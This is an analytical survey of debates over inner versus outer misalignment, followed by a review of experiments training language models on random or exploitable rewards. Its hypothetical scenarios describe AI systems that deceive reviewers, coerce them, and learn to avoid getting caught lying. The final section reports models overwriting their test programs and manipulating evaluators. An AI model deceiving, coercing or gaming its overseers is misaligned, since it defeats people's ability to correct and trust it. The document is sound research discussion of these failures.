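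The argument for this starts from the policy that training aims to find:

π* = the policy with the highest E[ r₁ + r₂ + … ], averaged over the training distribution

Suppose that training produces a harmful policy. If the policy is optimal by this measure, the objective and the training environment together favour a harmful policy, and the failure is outer. If it is not optimal, the training algorithm has failed to optimise fully. So if outer alignment holds, inner failures can come only from imperfect optimisation.

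Wentworth illustrates this with evolution, which "trained" humans for reproductive fitness in their ancestral environment. Wanting birth control pills did not reduce fitness there because the pills did not exist. It does now, so fitness in the ancestral environment is not aligned with fitness in the modern one, and birth control is an outer failure. Masturbation was already possible in the ancestral environment, and presumably wasted a little effort, but not enough for evolution to remove it quickly. Wentworth argues that humans probably would not masturbate if evolution had found the true optimum, so this is an inner failure. One commenter doubted the biology, suggesting that masturbation might improve fertility by getting rid of ageing sperm.

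The same kind of outer failure can occur without an inner optimiser. A virus does no planning, but one that spreads quickly among the rodents of one Pacific island may spread badly on the mainland. Wentworth's prototypical example of a true inner failure is a gene variant that biases which of a parent's genes the offspring inherit. Such a variant can persist even if it makes the organism somewhat less fit, because it exploits a weakness in how evolution searches.

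Under this definition, CoinRun is not an inner failure, although it is the standard example of one. Moving right earned as much reward as any other policy on the training levels, so the fault lies in the combination of reward function and levels.

Wentworth's definition has an advantage when the feedback comes from people, because it can classify a failure without our deciding how the objective would score a captive's click. Suppose the system that writes pull requests achieved the best possible score in training and could build a farm only after deployment. Both of Shah's scenarios are then outer failures on either reading of the objective, because the readings agree about every review in the training distribution.

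But trained networks rarely reach the exact optimum, so if the argument is taken literally, nearly every failure counts as a result of imperfect optimisation. A system that missed 2 percent of possible merges because its code was sometimes clumsy would not be optimal, but the clumsy code does not explain the farm. To avoid this problem, one must specify how close to the best score counts as optimal, as davidad did with his margin ε.

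Ngo mainly objected that almost every problem becomes an outer one. Training environments always differ from deployment, and developers cannot simulate every danger, so any dangerous behaviour that first appears in deployment will count as an outer failure. Ngo added that almost all plausible AI threats involve a system gaining access to capabilities it lacked in training, which makes them more like birth control than masturbation.

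Wentworth replied that the environments don't have to be identical, but that developers need training methods that cope with the changes they care about. He mentioned learning the environment's causal structure as a promising approach. He accepted, however, that a problem caused by distributional shift is always a failure of the training procedure or objective. Another commenter pointed out that attaching a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input would be enough for an outer failure, because a policy could behave well on inputs marked 0 and badly on those marked 1 and still score perfectly in training.

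That example shows how demanding it is to require that every system that does well in training also does well in deployment. Unless developers limit which policies are possible, some policy will always do well in training but not in deployment. Wentworth's appeal to better training methods amounts to limiting the policies that training is likely to find. This is a reasonable aim, but it concerns how systems generalise, which most researchers had discussed as inner alignment. Ngo quoted several of them to show that Wentworth's definition went against common usage.

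### Whether deception is always an inner failure

Wentworth's argument implies that, given perfect optimisation, deceptive alignment is always an outer failure, because the deceptive system is one of the policies that score best in training. Hubinger held that it is always an inner failure. He assumes infinite data, which would include any data point on which a deceptive model defects, so such a model cannot be optimal.

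One participant questioned whether a deceptive model has to give a wrong answer. It might return the correct output for every input, but use the process of computing one of them to hack the computer it runs on. Hubinger answered that the definition could count such effects as part of the output.

Wentworth objected that even infinite training data can have a different distribution from deployment. If the point where a model defects is rare in training but common in deployment, the model can score well in training and behave badly afterwards. Hubinger replied that he meant all the data from both training and deployment, and that perfect loss in supervised learning requires the right answer on every data point, however rare.

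Wentworth pointed out that this works only if identical inputs always have the same label. His example was a system that predicts cancer from MRI scans. An image is unlikely to occur twice in a real dataset, but in an infinite one images would repeat, and some would come from patients with and without cancer, because a scan does not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. The system can only choose the more frequent label. If 40 percent of patients with a certain image have cancer in the training data but 60 percent do in deployment, the best answer is "no cancer" in training and "cancer" in deployment.

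Human feedback has the same feature, since one reviewer may merge a patch that another would refuse. The optimal patch can therefore depend on how often each kind of reviewer judges the patches, so "optimal on every data point" is incomplete until somebody specifies the mix of reviewers. Hubinger could specify the reviewers the system meets in deployment, as he chose the deployment environment for reinforcement learning, but those reviewers are captives once the system has built its farm.

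His argument about deception also assumes that defecting lowers the score. It does on the idealised reading, so the deceptive system in Scenario 2 is an inner failure, as he says. But on the physical reading, defecting earns the system more merges than honest work would. A deceptive model can then be optimal even with unlimited data, which means deception is not always an inner failure.

Hubinger and Wentworth ended up agreeing on more than their definitions suggest. Both accepted that systems can generalise badly whether or not they contain an inner optimiser. In an update to his post, Wentworth accepted a narrower meaning of outer alignment that leaves generalisation out, and restated his argument:

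outer alignment + no generalisation error + full optimisation ⇒ alignment

He still thought that mesa-optimisers are a problem in their own right only when they exploit flaws in the training algorithm. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* recommends resolving such disputes by defining how to divide responsibility between the reward function and the training process. That would have helped Hubinger and Wentworth, but with human feedback people can agree on the division and still disagree about what the reward function is.

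### Rewards that nobody gave

A commenter on Shah's quiz raised a more basic objection to classifying failures by what the objective would have rewarded. Shah had argued that we do not know what rewards people would have given in situations that never came up. The commenter replied that we often do, because developers can run the reward function or the reward model, or ask the people who gave the feedback. But a reward that nobody gave did not change any of the network's parameters, so the commenter thought it made no sense to use it to classify the network's failures. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to be sceptical.

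The objection does not apply to Wentworth's original definition, which uses only the rewards available in training, but it does apply to Ngo's test and to the three-objective scheme, even when the reward is a program. In the thread under Wentworth's post, another commenter discussed the maze in which every door in training is red. He called the agent's failure outer if the designers reward it for reaching red objects, and inner if they reward it for reaching the door and it learns to go for red objects. But if nothing else in the training mazes is red, the two reward functions will, other things being equal, produce the same agent, which makes the same mistakes.

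Shah noted in his original post that if feedback is wrong only for inputs that never appear in training, correcting it does not change the resulting system.

Alex Turner makes a related criticism in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He compares loss to a chisel because it shapes the network but need not resemble the finished product. He argues that people who think of reward only as a description of what they want overlook how learning works.

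There are two exceptions. If training continues after deployment, the captives' clicks may become real rewards and influence what the system does next, but they would not explain why it built the farm. A system might also have read the company's rules and built the farm because it expected coerced merges to count. The rule would then have influenced the system, but through the text it read. Neither exception makes an unissued reward a cause of the original failure, so the objection succeeds as a criticism of diagnosis.

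It is a weaker objection to using the same definitions to judge an objective before the next round of training. Knowing what a reward function would return in new situations helps developers predict what will happen if they add those situations to training. Langosco and colleagues' remedy for CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels, worked because the reward function already gave the right rewards in those levels. If it had rewarded reaching the wall, the new levels would have strengthened the agent's habit of running right.

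Developers could do something similar with human feedback by staging coerced reviews in a simulation. Two companies could have identical feedback records, and therefore identical systems, even though one rewards every merge and the other gives no reward for a merge made under threat. If both add the staged reviews to training, the first company rewards its system for coercion, while the second teaches its system that coercion earns nothing. The second company can improve its system by widening the range of training situations, but the first has to change its feedback before widening the range. What each company would have rewarded therefore determines which repair will work, even though it did not cause the original failure.

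Hubinger's 2020 definition suits this use because it concerns what an objective would favour with unlimited data, rather than how one system went wrong. A comment on the same confusion makes a similar distinction. It describes outer and inner misalignment as threats, and outer and inner alignment as conditions that would together be sufficient for a particular safety plan. Developers can reject the categories as explanations of failure and still want an objective that gives bad policies low scores.

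They can apply this standard only if they have said how the feedback process treats unusual cases. A company that has never decided whether coerced merges count cannot tell which repair it needs. A good objective isn't sufficient, since the CoinRun agent failed even though its reward function was correct from the start. Turner doubts that a good objective is necessary. He points out that humans, the only generally intelligent minds known to have human-compatible values, did not get them by becoming inner aligned to a robust grading procedure. If he is right, an objective can be seriously wrong about situations that never come up in training and still help produce an agent with acceptable values.

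## Classifying failures by the feedback given in training, or by its causes

Another approach is to look only at the feedback people gave, since a reward that nobody gave cannot have caused a failure. Shah described a test of this kind alongside his quiz. Under this test, a failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the system generalised poorly and behaved badly as a result.

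Under Shah's test, CoastRunners is still an outer alignment failure, because the boat got points for circling during training, and CoinRun is still an inner one, because the agent got rewards only for reaching the coin. The designers are responsible only for the rewards under this test, whereas under Wentworth's definition they are also responsible for their choice of levels.

*AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), concludes from cases like InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store that the line between goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking can be vague. Under Shah's test, developers would classify such a case by checking the feedback record. If labellers saw harmful questions and rewarded detailed answers to them, the failure is outer. If no harmful questions came up, it is inner, however labellers would have rated the answers.

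Shah prefers this test to classification by hypothetical reward mainly because a failure's category suggests how to fix it. Developers can fix an outer failure by changing how they give feedback, and an inner one by training on more varied situations or otherwise changing how the system generalises. The second fix works only if the feedback would also be good in the new situations, which the test does not check.

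### Acts that the system never tried

Applying Shah's test requires knowing how people would have responded to other acts in the situations that came up, though not what they would have rewarded in situations that never did. Suppose a user requests a feature that would open a security hole. The system builds it and the reviewer merges it. Whether this feedback was bad depends partly on what the reviewer would have done if the system had left the feature out and explained the danger. If the reviewer would have refused that pull request, the feedback favours the wrong act.

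This is much easier to settle than a question about captives, because the request and the reviewers exist. The developers can write the safer version and ask the reviewers to judge it, several times if their verdicts vary.

Failures are also harder to classify when reviewers' verdicts vary. In Shah's scenarios the programmers always judge correctly, but real reviewers do not. The reviewers who merge 95 percent of useful patches and 10 percent of useless ones would wrongly refuse about 450 of 9,000 useful patches and wrongly merge about 100 of 1,000 useless ones. If one mistake were enough to make the feedback bad, every failure of a system trained by people would count as an outer alignment failure.

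A more workable standard is that feedback is good if it favours the right act on average. Independent errors then do not count against it, but shared errors do, such as trusting any patch that comes with a confident note.

### Right acts and right reasons

The test depends heavily on what "good feedback" means. On one definition, good feedback rewards good outputs and not bad ones. Both pull-request scenarios are then inner failures, because the programmers approved only useful pull requests during training.

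On a stricter definition, good feedback rewards a good output only if the system chose it for the right reasons. In Scenario 2, the system wrote useful code to trick the programmers, so each reward went to a good output chosen for a bad reason. By this definition the feedback was bad, so the failure is one of outer alignment. Scenario 1 is ambiguous because its description leaves out the system's reasons. Neither definition matches the majority answers in Shah's poll.

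Reviewers cannot give the stricter kind of feedback by reading code, because honest and deceptive systems may submit the same code. They would need a way to inspect the system's reasoning. Detecting deception would then be part of giving good feedback, although researchers have traditionally treated it as an inner alignment problem.

Shah also mentioned a standard for tasks that people can define formally. Feedback would be good if it caught every problem that someone could have credibly demonstrated to a polynomial-time verifier, an idealised checker whose working time grows only moderately with the size of the task. The feedback would fall short if reviewers missed a back door that an expert could have pointed out in the code, but not if they missed a motive that nobody could have demonstrated.

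Choosing a standard for good feedback raises the same question as the idealised reading, how much evaluators should know, but the answer has the opposite effect on the categories. If the training objective is what reviewers would approve after a week's reflection, submitting the hidden back doors that hurried reviewers merge is an inner failure, because the objective was sound and the reviewers measured it wrongly. If a week's reflection is instead the standard for good feedback, the failure is outer, because the merges were themselves bad feedback.

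### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Byrnes defends the distinction for one kind of training. He calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on a system's visible actions and the state of the world, not on what the system is thinking. His *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) argues that almost every reward function in the research literature fits this description. Examples of behaviourist rewards include rewards for winning at chess, reward models' scores of a chatbot's text, and a programmer's rating of a pull request based on its code.

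With such rewards, Byrnes counts a failure as outer if the system did the wrong thing and got a reward, or did the right thing and got punished. One of his examples, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), is a coding system that gets points when its code passes a set of tests, and that replaces the tests with a line that always reports success. He counts a failure as inner if the system did the right thing for the wrong reasons and got a reward, or did the wrong thing for the right reasons and got punished.

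He classifies both of Shah's scenarios as inner alignment failures, because nobody can point to a moment in training when the system acted against the programmers' intentions and still got a reward. Shah agreed that this matched his own test under the first definition of good feedback.

Byrnes has a practical reason for drawing the line there. If a reward function already rewards the right behaviour and nothing else, replacing it with another function of behaviour could only introduce mistakes. The system may still acquire bad motives, but the developers would have to address them in some other way, for instance by changing the training environment.

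If the reward also depends on the system's thoughts, this boundary disappears. A tool that inspected the network could lower the reward for useful code written as part of a deception, so the reward function could penalise doing "the right thing for the wrong reasons". Byrnes thinks that "inner" and "outer" then stop being a useful way to divide the problem. Shah replied that the words could keep a meaning if good feedback were defined as feedback that encourages doing the right thing for the right reasons. They disagree less about the facts than about whether to keep using the same terms. Byrnes defends the distinction mainly for systems trained on behaviour alone, and he thinks that training them this way is almost certainly a terrible plan.

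### Forced feedback and continued learning

Byrnes's view of the farm example is hard to reconcile with his kidnapping example, also from *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He counts that kind of forced feedback as specification gaming, and so roughly as an outer failure.

This is partly because he defines outer alignment in two ways. His verdict on Shah's scenarios depends on the rewards the system got in training. But in *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AI that he last revised in January 2026, outer alignment is a property of the reward function, which must give higher rewards when the system satisfies the designers' intentions than when it does not. That requirement covers situations that have never come up, so the choice between the idealised and physical readings matters again. On the physical reading, the reward function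 includes whatever people click, so it will reward clicks they are forced to make.

Byrnes also has in mind systems that never stop learning. One reader objected to his example of forced feedback, arguing that a system that coerced people while its values were forming would be punished for it. If it coerced them later, the reader argued, it must have learned to value whatever makes people give positive feedback, and that would not be specification gaming. Byrnes replied that a powerful learner keeps exploring, just as a chess program that has learned that losing its queen is bad can still discover that a queen sacrifice wins.

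On that assumption his verdicts are compatible. If training ended before the system built the farm, training never rewarded it for coerced clicks, and the failure is inner. If training continues and the clicks count as feedback, training rewards the system for behaviour its designers oppose, and the failure is outer from then on.

Continued learning also exposes a problem with Byrnes's definition of inner alignment, under which a system is inner aligned if its learned estimate of a plan's value matches the reward the plan would bring. Suppose the apparatus would reward forced clicks. A system that correctly predicts this is inner aligned and has a reason to build the farm, while a system that wrongly expects no reward is inner misaligned and leaves people alone. Byrnes recognises this dilemma for plans to hack the reward mechanism. He recommends that developers set the two categories aside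 there and judge each change to the value estimate by whether it brings the estimate closer to what they intend, even if it makes the estimate a worse prediction of reward.

### Lying and getting caught

Evaluators can punish a lie only if they discover it. A reward function that depends on behaviour therefore cannot distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes discusses this as an obstacle to inner alignment, because many different value estimates fit the same history of rewards. In a post about how training selects motives, Redwood Research makes the related point that an AI could behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours whether it wants reward for its own sake, follows a patchwork of context-dependent habits, or has an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

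Byrnes goes further and argues that a system will learn to avoid getting caught, because it can learn to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it, and no evaluator catches every violation, especially in borderline cases. Suppose a system attaches false notes to 40 pull requests during training. Reviewers discover that 38 of the notes are false and reject those pull requests, but they merge the other two. The rule "Reviewers reject pull requests with false notes" correctly predicts 38 of the 40 decisions, while "Reviewers reject pull requests when they discover that the note is false" predicts all 40. The training rewards the system for learning the second rule.

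Developers might respond by staging tempting opportunities to cheat and punishing the system when it takes one. Byrnes expects this to teach the system to recognise staged opportunities, not to dislike cheating. Similarly, a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished several times still wants to escape, and will leave if a riot opens the gates. Byrnes also doubts that a system will prefer "follow the rules" just because it is simpler. Game-playing programs already learn exceptions. In Pac-Man, for example, they learn that touching a ghost is bad unless it has turned blue.

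Shah thought Byrnes's conclusion was too strong. He argued that AI assistants that help people catch cheating only need to be good enough that the system in training cannot systematically exploit them. He accused Byrnes of implicitly assuming that the adversarial system had perfect abilities while the helpful ones had flaws. He also noted that rewards usually cover what a system did over a limited period, so secretly seeking power increases reward only if the benefits arrive within that period. Byrnes answered that planning need not be limited by the length of past training, giving the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. But he weakened part of his post in response, and stressed that his claim was about what a system would want to do if it were sure of getting away with it. Byrnes's argument gives a good reason to expect some pressure towards concealment, but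 not to treat the outcome as certain.

Rewards that depend on a system's thoughts may have the same weakness. One commenter pointed out that if a tool for reading thoughts sometimes makes mistakes, the system can learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, since his argument applies to at least some such rewards. An imperfect tool would therefore not meet the stricter definition of good feedback.

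In the lying example, the two readings of the training objective reappear as two goals that the system might learn. A system that avoids lying has learned what reviewers would want if they knew the facts, which is close to the idealised reading. A system that avoids getting caught has learned how the actual process responds, which is the physical reading. If reviewers catch every lie in training, the feedback fits both goals, and the failure is inner by Byrnes's definition whichever reading of the objective is right.

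If two lies get through, the system has earned rewards for bad behaviour, so the failure is at least partly outer. This too holds on both readings, because the two merges were bad feedback whether they count as mistaken measurements, as on the idealised reading, or as part of the objective, as on the physical one. Byrnes argues that some violations will always get through, which makes it hard to treat the lying problem as purely inner.

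### How far the rewards would have had to change

Bad feedback in training did not necessarily cause a system's failure. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo follows his test based on the original reward function with a second framing based on causes. How a system acts in a new environment depends on the rewards it received in training and on how it generalises from them. Ngo calls whatever affects that generalisation "inductive biases", such as a tendency to learn one rule over another that fits the data equally well. A failure is outer if incorrect rewards were its main cause, and inner if inductive biases were.

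To make this more precise, he suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. Researchers can estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. The failure is clearly outer if a few examples that people could easily have corrected had a large effect, and clearly inner if even large changes to the rewards would have made little difference.

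Classifying a failure by its causes suits random feedback better than counting errors does. The developers could correct the 550 mistaken verdicts among the 10,000, retrain the system several times to allow for chance in training, and see whether it still builds farms. If it does, the reviewers' mistakes did not cause the failure, however many there were. If correcting three merges that a frightened reviewer approved is enough to prevent the farm, those three mistakes matter more than the other 547.

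The measure does not specify which changes count. The remedy for CoinRun was to move the coin in a few training levels, a small change to the data that corrected no rewards. On the original levels, rewarding the agent for reaching the wall would have taught it much the same behavior. The failure is inner if developers may change only the rewards, but it looks more like a failure of the training setup if they may also add levels.

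Whether a failure counts as inner or outer also depends on the available technology. Ngo mentions speculative proposals to base rewards on a network's internal activity as well as its actions. If they work, more failures will count as outer, because developers could have prevented them by penalising the right internal activity. Ngo regards this as an advantage of his definition, because turning an inner failure into a more legible outer one is a step towards fixing it. Byrnes concluded from the same prospect that the categories stop being useful.

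### Goals inside the system

Ngo's preferred framing of alignment also defines a policy's goals, as internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with the policy's estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. A goal is final if the correlation remains when other features are held fixed, and instrumental if most of it disappears. For example, if a system values useful code only because useful code gets merged, the code's usefulness would not affect the system's estimates among outcomes with the same number of merges. Usefulness is then an instrumental goal, and merges may be a final one.

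On this account, a policy is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences. A policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. Ngo accepts that this definition is less precise than a behavioural one, but points to evidence that networks represent outcomes. DeepMind researchers found neurons in an agent trained to play the video game Quake III that became active when an opponent took the agent's flag, or when a teammate was holding one. The researchers did not establish exactly how those neurons influenced the agent's behaviour.

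A misaligned goal is then an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. Ngo gives several reasons to think that preventing misaligned goals this way would often be difficult in very capable systems. Policies with many different misaligned goals could earn as much reward as an aligned policy by behaving deceptively. There are also many ways to extend a goal to unfamiliar tasks, and developers have little control over which one a system adopts. He adds that even a small difference between a system's goals and human preferences could lead it to seek things like power as a means to its goals, though this is more a reason to worry about small errors than to think rewards could not correct them.

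The system in Scenario 2 is deceptive. It earned its rewards from accurate reviewers, so correcting their verdicts could not have helped. The failure is inner unless the developers could reward or penalise thoughts. Scenario 1 does not describe the system's goals, so it gives too little information to classify the failure.

### When the system keeps learning

The definitions so far assume that training ends before the failure. One reader asked Shah about a superintelligent system that causes a catastrophe during training, although its feedback is good and the situations it faces have not changed. Shah suggested treating everything before the system starts to carry out its plan as training and everything after as a test. He conceded that "generalisation" would be a misleading name if the later situations exactly repeated earlier ones, but he did not expect this to happen.

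For systems that keep learning in deployment, Ngo's last framing depends on how quickly feedback changes their goals. If the goals change easily and the system causes a bad outcome, better rewards would have prevented it, so he calls this an online outer alignment failure. If the goals resist correction, the cause came earlier. The failure is outer in his previous sense if better rewards earlier in training would have prevented it, and inner if strong inductive biases would have produced the goals whatever the rewards.

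Ngo asks whether the limit for "easily" is 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates, and answers that the framing describes a spectrum and needs no sharp line. A reader who wants a sharp line can borrow one from Paul Christiano, who relates the value of feedback to how fast a system can do irreversible harm. Good feedback has time to work in a low-stakes setting because harm requires many steps, but even excellent feedback may arrive too late in a high-stakes setting, where a system can disable human control in a few steps.

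Byrnes similarly expects most bad generalisation to correct itself in a system that keeps learning. The system tries a plan that it wrongly expects to be good, receives a low reward and revises its estimate. He makes exceptions for plans with irreversible results, such as the system copying itself elsewhere or editing its reward function, and for systems that deliberately avoid the experiences that would correct them.

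The farm is one of the exceptions, because in it the system captures the people who would have corrected it. Feedback given promptly might have changed the system's goals before that point, but afterwards its reviewers can no longer refuse anything. A commenter on Ngo's post expected such a system to resist much earlier, and to alter its own training so that rewards no longer affected it. In that case we learn little from how quickly feedback would change its goals, because the feedback never reaches them.

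### Mixed causes

Shah thought that asking for the main cause of a failure was an improvement, but that it was hard to make precise because failures often have no single root cause. Suppose that correcting three bad verdicts, adding twenty staged reviews, and starting the training from different parameters would each have prevented the farm on its own. To say which was the main cause, someone has to compare these changes, which have no common unit.

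He made a similar objection to his own test and to Byrnes's definition. Most failures will follow a mixture of good and bad feedback, and neither definition specifies how many bad rewards make a failure outer. Averaging over random errors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the averaged feedback can still favour the wrong act in 2 percent of situations. Ngo agrees that his causal classification is rough, because rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does. His measure can support claims of degree, such as that correcting 1 percent of the verdicts would have halved the risk, but it doesn't set a threshold for calling a failure outer.

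Shah's scenarios avoid the threshold problem because every verdict in training is correct, but the answers still vary widely. The table assumes that training ended before the system built the farm and that the system achieved the best possible score in training. "Either" means that the idealised and physical readings give the same answer.

| What the definition asks | Reading | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
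|---|---|---|---|
| Would the original reward function reward the farm? | Idealised | Inner | Inner |
| | Physical | Outer | Outer |
| Where do the designers' wishes, the design objective and the system's behaviour part ways? | Idealised | Inner | Inner |
| | Physical | Outer, and also inner if the system's aim is not merges | Outer, and also inner if the system's aim is not merges |
| Is every model that is optimal on the objective safe? | Idealised | Inner if the system is a mesa-optimiser, otherwise a failure of objective robustness | Inner |
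| | Physical | Outer | Outer |
| Do the objective and training environment together allow a harmful policy to score best? | Either | Outer | Outer |
| Did the feedback in training reward right acts and only right acts? | Either | Inner | Inner |
| Did it reward only right acts done for the right reasons? | Either | Ambiguous | Outer |
| Could different training rewards have prevented the behaviour? | Either | Inner if rewards depend only on behaviour, possibly outer if they can depend on thoughts | Inner if rewards depend only on behaviour, possibly outer if they can depend on thoughts |
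| Could different training rewards have prevented the system's final goals? | Either | Unclear, because the goals are unknown | Inner if rewards depend only on behaviour, possibly outer if they can depend on thoughts |
| If learning had continued, could better feedback have changed the goals in time? | Either | Outer if so, otherwise as in the row above | Outer if so, otherwise as in the row above |

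## What training experiments and real incidents show

Many definitions of inner and outer misalignment sort failures by what the training objective favours. These definitions are less useful for diagnosing a failure if the objective had little influence on what the system learned. Shah's scenarios are hypothetical, so they cannot show how much influence the objective has. Researchers have tested its influence by training language models on rewards that were random, easy to exploit or given by fallible judges. Two incidents at OpenAI also show how hard it is to classify failures outside a controlled experiment.

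### Rewards from a coin flip

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. They varied the rule that determined whether a response received a reward of 1 or 0, then tested the model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 percent of them.

| A response earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
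|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It gives the answer that the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| It gives a particular wrong answer that the model favoured before training | 24.1 |
| A simulated coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| It puts any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

When a coin flip decides the reward, the expected reward is 0.5 whatever the model writes. J is well defined but ranks all policies equally. By the formula for noisy feedback, the average update should be zero and the model should drift. Instead, the model improved almost three quarters as much as it did with correct rewards. Rewarding responses with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 eventually produced similar gains. With a probability of zero, nothing changed because the rewards never varied.

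GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so responses without a reward become less likely. If rewards are random and most rewarded answers are right, most unrewarded answers are right too. The high share of right answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work.

Shao and colleagues found a clue in the model's use of Python. Before training, 65 percent of its responses contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9 percent of problems right when it used code and 28 percent when it did not. Training with the coin raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6 percent. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4 percent without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from another family, from 36.8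 to 15.2 percent.

Their explanation for why random rewards strengthen an existing habit involves clipping, a part of GRPO. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or small piece of text. Clipping stops a reward from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by a set proportion, here 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches this limit at 0.06, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, but clipping limits the upward pushes on the less likely token. Over many updates, the model therefore increasingly favours what it already tended to write.

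When the researchers disabled clipping, or arranged training so that it never took effect, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, although performance in single runs could rise or fall by chance. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision is more definite about the role of clipping and states that these gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

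The results depended heavily on the model. Random and incorrect rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo models, and made some worse. Shao and colleagues suggest that these models had not learned an equally useful habit before the training began.

### Disputes about the gains

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on problems from the MATH-500 test. When given the first 60 percent of each problem, the model completed it word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made it worse.

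Wu and colleagues also questioned the scores measured before training. The Qwen model does much worse when its instructions come in the standard chat format, and they argue that much of the apparent gain comes from the model adapting to that format. *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also challenges the scores that such papers report for untrained models. One commenter replied that a better test might raise the scores before and after training by the same amount, which would leave the gain unchanged.

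Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the explanation based on clipping. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also used random rewards to train a Llama model that had already been trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training became unstable and performance collapsed. They conclude that strong models are more likely to benefit from random rewards because these waste less of the learning signal when most answers are already right.

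That argument explains why a strong model loses less, but not why the model improves. In their calculation, the average loss equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have provided, so nothing useful is left on average. Their case against memorisation is also weaker than it looks, because they state that both the original Llama model and the model it learned from show signs of having seen MATH-500.

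Other experiments separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the model. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left accuracy flat with simpler algorithms but could raise or lower it considerably with GRPO and a close relative. On a toy problem with no language model, GRPO drifted towards the choices that were initially more likely, while plain REINFORCE did not. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of an OLMo-2 model, from different stages of its development, received identical responses and identical random rewards. One version gained more on average than the other, so luck in which responses were rewarded cannot explain the difference.

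*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to shortcuts that retrieve memorised answers. *Mirage or Method?* links such odd results to how well a model could already do the task.

Researchers disagree about whether the model became better at mathematics. But if random rewards changed its behaviour in a consistent direction, that direction must have come from the algorithm, the model's earlier training or both. The expected reward was the same for every policy, so it could not have determined the direction.

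Failures strengthened by random feedback are hard to classify as inner or outer. Suppose bored raters click at random on a chatbot's replies, and training on their clicks strengthens a bad habit the chatbot already had. On the idealised reading, the failure is inner, because attentive raters would have marked the habit down. On the physical reading, every reply has the same expected reward, so Ngo's test based on the original reward function cannot classify the failure, because the habit earns neither high nor low reward. Classifying by causes does not help much either. The algorithm and the earlier training determined which habit grew, which suggests an inner failure, but accurate ratings might well have prevented it, which suggests an outer one.

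### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Most developers use rewards that usually track the right answer. Gupta and Joshi found that random errors in such rewards mostly slow learning, as the formula for noisy feedback predicts. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.85 percent when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30 percent, even though right answers still earned more than wrong ones on average.

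These percentages suggest that a favourable expected reward doesn't guarantee learning. They do not contradict the damage Zhu and Kang found from wrong answer keys, since Shao's model also gained less with wrong answers (24.1 points) than with correct ones (29.1 points).

Errors that a model can trigger do more harm. Egashira and colleagues made a checker for arithmetic problems accept wrong answers containing the word "python". Training against this checker lowered the model's accuracy to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a sound checker. When the fault instead applied to responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. The model did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time, because doing so offered too little advantage.

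Shao and colleagues had earlier rewarded any response containing "python", whether or not it was correct. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99 percent of its answers, and its accuracy rose. Egashira's checker looks like a better reward because it also rewarded correct answers, yet it ruined performance. In the Qwen model, writing Python usually came with a serious attempt at the problem, so rewarding Python also strengthened those attempts.

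This gives some support to Turner's doubt that a good objective is necessary. Training on an objective that ignored correctness made the model more accurate because of what the model already associated with the rewarded behavior. The support is limited because accuracy on a mathematics test is far simpler than acceptable values, and the same reward did little to improve accuracy in other model families.

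Whether a reward counts as a mistake also depends on what the designers intended. Gupta and Joshi note that if the intended reward is for valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps should not earn it. Qwen's responses with invented program output, for example, earn full marks if the objective covers only the final answer, but a reviewer who knew that no program had run might not reward them. Under the modest version of the idealised reading, the classification would depend on whether the reviewer knew this.

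Some experiments let the model alter the checker. In work by Khalifa and colleagues, a model could overwrite the program that tested its code, and it learned to do so in two of eight cases that used reinforcement learning alone. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi list, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up manipulating its evaluator 99.9 percent of the time and solving 1.2 percent of the tasks.

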